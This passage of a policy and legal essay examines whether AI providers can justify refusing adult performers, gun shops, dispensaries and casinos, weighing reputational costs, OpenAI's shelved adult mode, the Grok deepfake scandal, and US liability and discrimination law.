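A court probably would not enforce a use restriction against someone who had only downloaded a model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that companies probably have no copyright in their models' weights, since a training process generates these numbers and they work like a procedure. An open-source license normally depends on copyright, because anyone who breaks its conditions loses permission to copy the work. If the weights are not copyrighted,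 nobody needs the company's permission to copy them, so the company cannot enforce the conditions by withdrawing it.

The company could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Users regularly upload copies of models under different licenses, so the performer might never have accepted the original terms. US copyright law also overrides some contract claims that would give a company copyright-like control over material it doesn't own. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In 1996, one federal appeals court ruled that almost any simple contract could stand. In 2022, another rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics that Genius didn't hold the rights to.

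Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more willing to enforce bans on harmful uses than bans on building a competing model, because courts may see bans on harmful uses as protecting privacy or public safety. By that reasoning, a company could defend a ban on impersonating people more easily than a ban on a consenting performer's captions, because the caption ban protects nobody in particular. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are bad.

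They also found that model makers had suspended accounts but had never sought money or a court order to enforce their terms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that in July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. The case is a poor guide to the performer's risk because it involves xAI's own service and an alleged crime. If she runs a downloaded model at home and makes only lawful content, its maker is very unlikely to sue her.

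### Hosts and app stores

If the performer uses Kimi through a hosting company, she has to follow the host's rules as well as the model's license, and the host can enforce its rules without going to court by closing her account. Moonshot's own service is unlikely to suit explicit work because selling pornography is a crime in China. A company that rents out processors has less reason to look at her captions than one that sells a model's answers, but it can also ban sexual content in its terms.

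App stores are a problem mainly for people who sell software to performers. Apple and Google have long kept pornographic apps out of their stores, so the developer of an explicit caption-writing app would probably have to offer it as a website. To sell subscriptions, the developer would also need a payment processor and a bank, either of which may refuse the business. A performer can avoid most of these obstacles by running a small model on her own computer.

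### Who is inconvenienced and who is shut out

OpenAI's rules inconvenience the casino and the gun shop, but each can use Anthropic's models for the task those rules forbid, or an open-weight model that is good enough for customer questions. The dispensary can run its own model, so it doesn't have to rely on a provider that is unsure about state and federal law.

The performer is worse off but not shut out of AI. She can use a leading closed model for her schedule and a smaller open-weight model for her captions for well under $100 a month in total, if she has the patience to set this up and accepts more editing. A performer who can't manage the technical work has to rely on Grok or a specialist site, and either may change its rules. The developer of the caption-writing app is closer to being shut out, because the app's host, payment processor or bank could each stop the business on its own.

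Businesses excluded from ChatGPT's shopping feature or advertising have no equivalent substitute. A gun shop that can't advertise there can still write its advertisements with another model, but it can't show them to people using ChatGPT. It can buy advertising elsewhere, so the loss is modest as long as most customers find shops in other ways. If people came to do most of their shopping through one or two chat apps, being refused a listing would hurt the shop far more than being refused a chatbot.

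## The commercial and reputational argument for refusing

A closed provider that turns away the performer with 250 subscribers gives up between $27 and $54 a month. It may worry more about a school district or a bank that pays far more for the same model and doesn't want to share a supplier with a pornographer. The argument for refusing her on these grounds runs as follows:

1. Serving a stigmatized industry would associate the provider with it, and the association would cost the provider customers, staff, investors or business partners.
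2. That cost would exceed the revenue from the industry.
3. A company may turn away business that costs it more than it earns.
4. So the provider may refuse the industry.

Premises 1 and 2 are predictions that evidence could confirm or refute. Premise 3 is a moral claim, and someone could reject it while agreeing that the provider would lose money.

### Whose distaste, and what it costs

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste that people will give up money to satisfy. Some employers avoid a group because they dislike dealing with its members, and they earn less as a result. Others don't share the dislike but avoid the group to keep customers who do. Competition works against an employer's own prejudice, since a rival without it can hire the people he rejects, but it doesn't work against customers' prejudice, because a business that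 ignores it loses sales.

Becker's distinction implies that a provider citing its reputation must show that other people's distaste would cost it money. A founder who turns away profitable work because he finds pornography degrading is paying for his own taste, which may be respectable but isn't a commercial reason.

Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found evidence of such a cost in the stock market. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), they compared US companies in alcohol, tobacco and gambling with similar companies in other industries. Pension funds and other institutions exposed to public opinion held fewer of these "sin stocks", and fewer analysts followed them. The shares also returned roughly 3 percentage points more a year. The usual explanation is that a share's price falls when many investors shun it, so the remaining buyers earn more on each dollar they invest. The lower price also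 makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. A business that earns $100 million a year indefinitely is worth $1.25 billion to investors who want an 8 percent return, but only about $909 million if they want 11 percent.

Researchers dispute the size of this penalty. Some of the extra return may have compensated investors for the risk of lawsuits, especially over tobacco. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) attributes the extra return to the companies' high profitability and cautious investment. The 2009 study also measured companies in the shunned trades, not their suppliers. Casinos buy spreadsheets and payroll software, and few people think of the vendors as gambling businesses.

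### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI has come closer than any other large provider to testing the argument in public. In May 2024, when it first said it was exploring erotica, Joanne Jang, who helped write its Model Spec, distinguished erotica from sexual images of real people, saying that "enabling deepfakes is out of the question, period" (Michigan Public, 2024).

In August 2025, Sam Altman said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI had resisted products that would raise revenue but conflict with its long-term goals, such as a "sexbot avatar". Two months later, he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults in December. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

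People disagreed from the start about whether the feature would make money. OpenAI was losing more than it earned, and the researcher Zilan Qian predicted "quick money" from erotica. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Dating chatbot expert* that Qian had counted about 29 million active users of chatbots built for romantic or sexual bonding. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT and OpenAI's business would suffer. His objection is close to Becker's customer case, though the parents he described would act out of fear for their children as well as distaste.

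Altman had not warned his staff about the announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing only hours before the announcement. When it briefed the council in January 2026, all eight members opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the controls. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Employees raised other concerns, including compulsive use and a drift toward more extreme content. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after objecting to the plan, TechRadar reported. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections, and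 she disputes the reason it gave.

OpenAI repeatedly delayed the launch of adult mode. In December 2025, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026, according to ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT*. In early March, OpenAI said it was delaying the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. By then, OpenAI planned to include only text.

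Later that month, OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely and said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Engineers found it hard to make models write explicit text reliably after training them to avoid it. Models trained on sexual material also described bestiality and incest, and filters did not reliably catch this content. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside" and preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants for businesses.

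Only the investors' objection fits the reputational argument. They thought the association would cost more than the feature would earn, which combines premises 1 and 2. The advisers thought the product might hurt its users, which would be a reason to drop it even if nobody found out. The training problem made the feature more expensive and riskier to build. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but OpenAI had enough other reasons that we can't tell from this case whether reputation alone would have stopped the launch.

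Adult mode was also for people who wanted to talk to ChatGPT about sex, whereas the performer wants advertising copy. She is unlikely to become dependent on a model that writes her captions, though her subscribers might become attached to messages it helped her write.

By September 2026, OpenAI had set no new launch date for adult content in ChatGPT but had not ruled it out, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

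### Estimating who is an adult

OpenAI planned to keep minors out of adult mode with software that estimates a user's age. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the protections for teenagers.

Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* puts the error rate of OpenAI's age-prediction system above 10 percent. The Decoder and Engadget report that the system at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would have access to erotica if adult mode were open to every account classified as adult. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would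 ever be foolproof.

The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the version for teenagers. OpenAI could catch more minors by treating more doubtful cases as underage, but it would then misclassify more adults. An adult can correct the mistake by verifying their age with a contractor, Persona, using a selfie or an identity document. A minor classified as an adult has no reason to correct it, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that accounts already classified as adult don't see the option to verify.

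OpenAI could close much of this gap by requiring a Persona check from everyone who turned on erotica. But many people would hesitate to show a passport before reading it, so fewer would probably use the feature, and the "relatively small upside" would shrink further.

Age estimation is a much weaker reason to refuse the performer. She could prove her age once, and the drafts would go only to her. Her subscription site already has to control who sees what she publishes. The problem would return if a company built an erotic chatbot on OpenAI's API, because OpenAI would then depend on that company to check the age of every end user.

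OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in August, announced a further use of age estimation: a separate version of ChatGPT for users the company identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested this version and called it an "unacceptable risk" because several protections did not work as advertised. Although the failures concerned alerts to parents, friend-like behavior and homework rather than erotica, parents who don't trust the teen version are unlikely to trust OpenAI to keep their children out of an adult one.

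### What happened to Grok

xAI allowed sexual content before it had reliable safeguards against abuse. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could post a picture of a real person and tell Grok to alter it. Some asked it to undress children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Gadget Review's *EU Probe Targets Grok Over 3 Million Sexual Deepfakes* gives a total of over 3 million sexualized images in under two weeks.

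Governments reacted within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect the same day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, and xAI promised tighter controls. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images of celebrities were still on the service. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July to order permanent safeguards after Grok made sexualized images of her.

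The outcry was overwhelmingly about images of people who had not consented, or of children, who could not. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes users making these images from ordinary photographs people had posted online. The episode is therefore strong evidence that non-consensual intimate imagery damages a provider, but weak evidence about the effect of written erotica or a performer's pictures of herself.

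The Grok scandal still affected OpenAI. Axios reported that it had frightened investors before OpenAI dropped adult mode, even though OpenAI's plan excluded images. This supports premise 1, though awkwardly, since it shows that a company can suffer because people confuse its product with another. It also suggests that a company could make the difference obvious and enforce it instead of refusing all sexual content.

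The commercial damage to xAI is harder to establish. *Elon Musk's AI Runs on Porn While X Shadowbans OnlyFans Creators*, an opinion article in the Riverfront Times, says that visits to Grok's website fell 22 percent between January and May, more than for any other major chatbot. The scandal may have driven people away, but so may tighter image rules or better competitors. The article also says that X, which Musk controls along with Grok, demotes adult posts and labels them unsafe for advertisers. If so, Musk's companies sell sexual content to subscribers who want it but demote it on X, which looks much more like a response to advertisers' distaste than to Musk's own.

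Revenue figures from permissive services can also include money from abuse. O'Brien reports that engagement on Civitai, the image-model site, dropped after it blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025. A provider that permits only consensual material should therefore expect to earn less than a permissive service's traffic would suggest.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider has $10 billion a year in revenue from ordinary customers and keeps 40 percent of any revenue as profit, so its ordinary profit is $4 billion. It is considering whether to write explicit text for verified adult businesses. All the numbers below are invented, and each row gives low, middle and high estimates.

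| Input | Low | Middle | High | Middle effect on yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from adult businesses | $100 million | $150 million | $200 million | +$60 million |
| Share of ordinary revenue lost through association | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | −$20 million |
| Yearly chance of a scandal that costs 10% of ordinary revenue | 1% | 2% | 4% | −$8 million |
| Age and consent checks | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

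On the middle estimates, the provider gains $22 million a year by serving these businesses. But if it loses 2 percent of its ordinary revenue, that alone costs $80 million in profit, and serving them leaves it $38 million worse off. If any one of the other inputs takes its worst value instead, the provider still gains: $2 million with low adult revenue, $14 million with a high chance of scandal and $12 million with expensive checks.

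So the result depends on how many ordinary customers leave. The provider breaks even at a loss of 1.05 percent, which is the $42 million left after the checks and the expected cost of scandal, divided by $4 billion. None of the companies in these disputes has published a measurement of that share, so an executive's decision to serve or refuse will depend on a guess about whether it is above or below 1.05 percent.

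The provider's size also matters. If the same adult businesses went to a provider with only $1 billion in ordinary revenue, that provider could lose about 12 percent of that revenue before serving them became unprofitable. This fits a prediction by the futurist Tracey Follows, who told Axios that most big enterprise providers would stay out of the adult market and leave it to more entrepreneurial companies.

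If the provider allows more than text, the chance of scandal becomes the deciding factor. With the other middle estimates unchanged, serving would be unprofitable if that chance exceeded 7.5 percent a year. A tool with weak safeguards that edits photos of strangers to make them appear nude would almost certainly exceed that threshold.

### How much association each task carries

The example assumes that the model writes explicit text. If the performer wants help with her bookkeeping, hardly anything connects the provider's name with pornography. A journalist can quote an explicit caption and name the model that wrote it, but a correct expense total would look the same for any customer. Helping her this way would not drive away a meaningful number of ordinary customers, so even her small subscription is worth having. The argument can therefore support refusing to write captions much more easily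 than refusing to serve the performer at all.

A cautious provider might reply that taking a stigmatized customer's money is enough to prompt a hostile headline. Some banks evidently thought this way when they cited "franchise risk" over gun makers and pornographers. Their documents show that they feared a loss, but don't establish that customers would have left because a bank gave such a business a checking account.

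Gun shops are different because the public is divided about them. Serving a gun shop may annoy some of a provider's corporate clients, but refusing may annoy gun owners and the officials who have spent years attacking banks for turning away gun businesses. The table would need another row for customers lost by refusing. That loss is probably close to zero for pornography, which few politicians will defend, but for guns it could be large enough to reverse the result.

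A provider could also weaken the association by publicly promising to serve every lawful business on the same terms, since people could then infer little about its views from any one customer. People don't usually think a telephone company endorses its callers. Anthropic's statement that it doesn't categorically exclude any industry gives it some of this protection when a gun shop uses Claude for a product page.

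OpenAI's experience suggests that a neutral rule offers limited protection. Altman defended adult mode on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", and critics still attacked the company for offering erotica. A principle is less convincing when the company announces the controversial product itself and expects to profit from it. A neutral rule would probably work better for a business tool that the provider doesn't advertise as sexual, though the provider would still seem more involved than a telephone company because its model writes the captions.

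### Acting on other people's distaste

A provider that calculates correctly may still only be passing on other people's prejudice. A restaurant that turned away Black diners in 1960 could have been right that white diners would otherwise leave, but that would not have excused the refusal. Premise 3 is therefore too broad. A company may usually avoid unprofitable business, but not necessarily when the loss comes from its customers' prejudice.

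A defender of refusal can answer that objecting to pornography is different from objecting to someone's race. Some people have decided not to support the industry because of how it treats performers, and a provider may respect that judgment in its customers as it would in its staff. That is fair, but the argument then depends on whether the objection is a good one. The provider can no longer say that it takes no position on pornography and is only protecting its revenue.

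Refusals may also help maintain the stigma that providers cite. If the large companies turn away adult work, more of it goes to small services with less money for age and consent checks. Some of those services will have scandals, which will make the industry look even less suitable for a respectable supplier. A single provider can reply that pornography was stigmatized long before chatbots existed and that its own decision changes very little. That reply is weaker for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, because each one's refusal makes serving the industry more expensive for the others. A school district that objects to sharing a supplier with pornographers can threaten to leave OpenAI only while another leading provider refuses to serve the industry.

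## The legal risks of serving these industries

Besides bad publicity, AI providers may worry about lawsuits and prosecutions. Some liability is output-triggered, meaning that it depends on what the model produces. A sexual image of a child, for example, is illegal no matter who requests it. Other liability is customer-triggered, meaning that it depends on whom the provider supplies, even if the customer uses the model only to schedule staff. Refusing to serve an industry removes the customer-triggered risk, but it reduces the output-triggered risk only if people in that industry would have requested illegal outputs.

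### Sexual images of children and of people who did not consent

US federal law makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse material. The ban includes AI images indistinguishable from photographs of a real minor, and photographs of real children altered to make them sexual. An online company that learns of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, though it has no federal duty to search for it.

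No lawful adult business needs child sexual abuse material, so a provider can ban it without hurting adult performers. Enforcing the ban is harder. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that creating the material is illegal even for safety testing, which makes it harder for the company to test how well its safeguards work. OpenAI bans users who try to generate it. If the offender is using another company's app, OpenAI tells the developer and bans the developer only if the problem persists, so a business doesn't automatically lose access because of one user, even for content this serious.

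The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers non-consensual intimate imagery, including realistic AI fakes. According to the National Law Review, knowingly publishing such an image became a crime immediately, and since 19 May 2026 online platforms have also had to remove these images on request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the deadline as 48 hours and the penalty as $53,088 per violation. The removal duty applies to services that provide a forum for user-generated content. This probably includes a public gallery of users' AI pictures, but it is less clear that it includes a chatbot that sends each picture only to the person who asked for it.

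The FTC, which enforces the removal duty, has warned 12 "nudify" websites, according to Jurist's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its template letter, the FTC complains that the recipient gives people no way to request the removal of images on its platform. A provider that removes such images on time should therefore avoid this penalty, even if its model made them. The Act covers only visual depictions, so it does not apply to the performer's captions.

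Minnesota has gone further by making the tool's owner liable. A law in force since 1 August 2026 lets the state fine technology companies that enable the creation of AI nudes of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued five days before the law took effect, and a federal judge twice refused to suspend it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge said a company facing irreparable harm would have sued sooner. He also called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to Gizmodo.

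Laws like Minnesota's make it riskier to help a performer edit her own photographs, because the software works the same way on a stranger's. Before offering her the software, a provider would have to check what each state allows when the person shown has consented.

### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires a commercial website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. The adult industry wanted the Court to apply strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to use the least restrictive method. The Court voted six to three to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A site that breaks the Texas law can owe $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get access.

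A general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to reach the one-third threshold, even if it writes the performer's captions. A website built around an erotic chatbot probably would, and the company running it would then have to check its visitors' ages. Other states have passed similar laws, some with lower thresholds, such as one-quarter in Kansas.

The UK's Online Safety Act has no such threshold. It requires services within its scope to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from pornography, including pornographic images made by a service's own AI. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But as Parliament passed it in 2023, the Act's definition of pornography for these duties excludes text-only content, so a service could need age checks for the performer's pictures but not for her captions alone.

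Both laws mainly concern who can see the material, so they matter far more for a public adult mode than for drafts that go only to the performer.

### Section 230 and text written by a model

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a gambler posts a lie about a casino manager on a forum, the manager can sue the gambler but usually not the forum. If a chatbot generates the false claim, the company behind it would find it much harder to argue that someone else provided the information.

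Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't protect AI output, according to Reason. A provider could reply that the user supplied the request and the model only rearranged what it had learned from other people's writing. An article in the Daily Journal argues that this reply should fail when the chatbot produces a false statement that didn't exist before. The statute also treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of that information, so calling the user a co-author may not help. An AI provider has a better case when a performer pastes in her own caption and the model corrects the spelling.

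Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts a 2024 ruling that let X keep its protection when it used AI to moderate posts with two rulings involving Meta. In the Meta cases, the same federal court found that the company might lose protection if its AI tools improved or revised advertisements, depending on how much they contributed. A source told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a lawsuit over harm to a user, had not raised Section 230 in its defense. In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned their photographs into abuse material. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) says their suit could test the law's boundaries.

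Losing Section 230 protection would not by itself make a provider liable, because a plaintiff would still need a valid claim. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes how OpenAI won a Georgia case under ordinary defamation law. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that its answers could be wrong. In a Florida case, a court allowed claims against Character.AI to proceed because the company may have owed a duty of care to a minor who used its chatbot.

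A dispensary's chatbot can hurt a customer by recommending a dangerous dose, and a gun shop's chatbot can do the same by giving bad advice about unloading a pistol. An explicit caption that a performer requests about herself has no obvious victim. Federal obscenity law can apply to text, and Section 230 has never protected anyone from federal criminal prosecution, but prosecutors now rarely bring obscenity cases over material made by and for adults.

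Even a provider that would win a suit may find it harder to end it early. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *section 230*, object that the law's main value was getting weak cases thrown out at the start.

### Prostitution and cannabis

FOSTA, a 2018 federal law, made it a crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. The law also removed Section 230's protection from some sex-trafficking claims. A defendant can escape conviction on the basic charge by proving that promoting prostitution was legal in the place the service targeted, which could help a company that makes booking software for licensed Nevada brothels.

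Selling videos is not prostitution in the ordinary legal sense, so FOSTA gives a provider little reason to refuse the performer. The risk would rise if she also sold sex in person and the provider knowingly built a tool to advertise it. Even then, prosecutors would have to prove the provider's intent, and knowing that some customers might misuse a general chatbot would not be enough. Many companies acted before courts had interpreted the law. Craigslist closed its US personal ads within days of the Senate's vote, saying it could not risk its other services.

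Cannabis is the clearest case of a customer creating legal risk for a provider, because a recreational dispensary's sales are federal crimes. Someone who knowingly helps with those sales and intends them to succeed could be guilty of aiding and abetting. Knowingly accepting more than $10,000 of the proceeds in one bank transaction can also be a crime. A small shop's monthly subscription would not reach that amount, but a dispensary chain's annual contract might.

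The legal risk still depends on the task. Federal law separately forbids using the internet to advertise an unauthorized sale of a controlled substance, so writing an email about a holiday sale is riskier than drafting the staff rota. Federal prosecutors have mostly left state-licensed sellers alone, but they generally have five years to bring a case, so the next administration could prosecute a provider for work it does now.

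### Fleites v. MindGeek

Serena Fleites, whose story led the card networks to cut off Pornhub in 2020, sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, in June 2021. She sued under a federal trafficking law that lets victims sue those who knowingly benefit from taking part in a trafficking venture, or who conspire to do so. Visa had processed payments for MindGeek but had not made or hosted any video, so the suit tests how far a company can be held liable for what its customers do.

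In 2022, Judge Cormac Carney let part of the case against Visa continue, although he wrote that Fleites had no basis for claiming that Visa directly participated in the trafficking, according to Vice. Visa had not lost the case, but it then stopped allowing its cards to be used to buy advertisements through MindGeek's advertising company. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Visa disagreed with the ruling but gave the "new uncertainty" it had created as the reason for the change.

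A different judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed every claim against Visa in September 2025. Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025) explains that Hsu thought Fleites had plausibly alleged that Visa knew of serious misconduct. But conspiracy also required an agreement and an intent to further the crime, and continuing to provide a routine payment service showed neither.

Fleites revised her complaint, and on 9 July 2026 Hsu allowed two claims to proceed, one for conspiracy under the trafficking law and one under California's unfair-competition law. They proceeded because she now alleged preferential treatment beyond a routine commercial relationship, according to Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026). Her lawyer says Visa exempted MindGeek from its merchant standards because MindGeek brought in so many transactions. Hsu permanently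 dismissed a separate civil-conspiracy claim, Payments Dive reported.

Eleven days later, the same judge permanently dismissed the claims against hedge-fund companies that had lent MindGeek money. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) found that the plaintiffs had identified no report from which these lenders would have learned of the alleged conspiracy. The lenders had also charged fixed interest instead of taking a share of the business, and their contracts prohibited unlawful conduct. They had left in 2018, before the publicity about abuse on Pornhub.

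No court has yet decided whether the allegations against Visa are true. In November 2026, Pornhub's companies won preliminary approval to settle child victims' class claims for $120 million, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod for $120M Child Content Class Deal*, but the settlement doesn't resolve the claims against Visa.

Hsu's rulings suggest that an AI provider is safer if it serves an adult site on its standard terms and acts on reports of abuse, and at more risk if it learns that the site hosts abuse and then relaxes its own rules to keep a valuable account. Refusing the whole industry would also avoid that risk, along with the cost of a lawsuit like Visa's, which has already lasted more than five years.

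### Ordinary service and aiding wrongdoing

Two unanimous Supreme Court decisions favor companies that supply customers in the ordinary way. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the terrorist group ISIS. The companies knew in general that ISIS members used their services, but had given them the same service as everyone else. The Court held that this was not conscious, culpable participation in the attack.

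In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that US gun makers kept supplying dealers even though they knew some sold to traffickers who armed drug cartels. The Supreme Court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, because it had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers helped with, and failing to police independent dealers was not enough. A US statute also protects gun makers and sellers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. That statute doesn't protect an AI provider that serves a gun shop, because the provider doesn't make or sell guns, but the provider can use the Court's reasoning about aiding and abetting.

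These decisions help providers most with work like bookkeeping, where the gun shop gets the same product as a shoe shop. They help less if a provider designs a chatbot for one customer and knows that the customer uses it to break the law. A claim of benefiting from trafficking is easier to prove in one respect than a claim of aiding terrorism, because it can succeed against a defendant who only "should have known" about the crime, though the victim must still show that the defendant took part in the venture.

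### The four businesses

| Business | Output-triggered risk | Customer-triggered risk | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult performer | Images of minors or of people who did not consent | Low for videos and captions | Her identity, plus age and consent records for anyone else shown |
| Firearms retailer | Dangerous advice, or help with an illegal sale | Low without knowing participation in a crime | Federal license |
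| Cannabis dispensary | Online advertising, or harmful advice about doses | Substantial, because its sales break federal law | State license, which doesn't remove the federal risk |
| Online casino | Bets from minors, or from places where it has no license | Low if it is licensed | License, and the age and location of each gambler |

Legal risk doesn't determine the providers' rules. If it did, they would refuse the dispensary first, because it is the only one of the four whose licensed work breaks federal law. Yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names dispensaries in its usage policy, and both restrict the performer's captions. Fear of liability may explain a ban on sexual images of real people, but it doesn't explain why a provider would restrict captions more than cannabis menus.

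### From risky outputs to a refused trade

Because some sexual images are illegal, a provider can sensibly refuse to serve a site whose main product is fake nudes of strangers. That isn't a reason to refuse the whole adult industry, including a performer who sells videos of herself, because the people who make illegal images are often not in the industry at all. The deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found depicted people ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. They also cite a finding that 15 percent of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected to their school, which is not a reason for AI providers to refuse to serve schools.

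Turning away the performer would also not stop an anonymous user from uploading a classmate's photograph. The provider needs safeguards that apply to everyone to prevent that, and once it has them, serving the performer adds less risk.

The provider's best reply is that general safeguards can't tell a consenting performer from a victim, so the provider would have to check age and consent case by case, which is expensive and error-prone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 performers each submit 100 explicit pictures a month for editing, and one picture in every 1,000 shows someone who did not agree. If reviewers catch 95 percent of those, five still get through each month. No realistic error rate is zero, and one of the five could show a child with a forged identity card. If the reviewers also wrongly reject 2 percent of the rest, they turn away nearly 2,000 lawful pictures.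 At 50 cents a picture, the checks cost $50 a month per performer, almost twice the $27 that a performer might pay for a month of drafts.

This is a strong reason to refuse explicit images of real people, even when a performer says she is the person shown, but a much weaker reason to refuse help with her captions. A provider can check her age once, and a caption about herself requires nobody else's consent. Her bookkeeping needs no such checks. The reply also fails for the gun shop, since a provider can look up its federal license number in a government database in about a minute.

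## Whether the law can require an AI provider to serve

US law generally lets a private business choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a case about a soap maker that refused to supply shops that cut its prices, the Supreme Court said a company may decide whom to deal with as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. An adult performer whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away therefore has no claim unless an exception applies.

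### Discrimination law

The federal civil rights law that covers hotels and restaurants doesn't prohibit discrimination based on occupation. Neither does Section 1981, an older statute that forbids racial discrimination in making contracts of any kind, including a contract for an AI model. A performer could sue under Section 1981 if a provider rejected her for being Black, but not if it rejected her for making pornography.

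California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is broader. It applies to every kind of business and lists more characteristics, including sex and sexual orientation. Courts treat that list as illustrative. In *White v. Square, Inc.* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that a person can sue without opening an account if they visit a website intending to use its services and encounter terms that exclude them.

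The plaintiff in that case, Robert White, was a bankruptcy lawyer. The terms of Square, a payment firm now called Block, barred payments to bankruptcy lawyers and payments for adult entertainment, firearms, betting and escorts. White won the right to sue but lost the case. In *White v. Block* (2022), the California Court of Appeal found that Block excluded a kind of transaction, not a kind of person, since a bankruptcy lawyer could still use the service for other work. White objected that the rule also covered lawyers whose payments carried little risk. The court replied that a policy needs only a reasonable relation to a legitimate business aim, and that judges shouldn't second-guess how a company manages risk. The opinion is unpublished, so other California courts can't rely on it, but it applies a 1991 decision of the state's Supreme Court that binds them.

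A ban on explicit captions would almost certainly survive this test because it restricts a use and applies to every customer. The performer would have a better case if a provider also refused to help with her bookkeeping. The California Court of Appeal left open whether the Act can protect an occupation, and it quoted an earlier decision that a restaurant may not refuse to serve police officers merely because of their job. The provider would answer that the 1991 decision lets businesses protect their reputations. A judge would then have to decide whether a performer's expense totals threaten anyone's reputation, and the performer might win.

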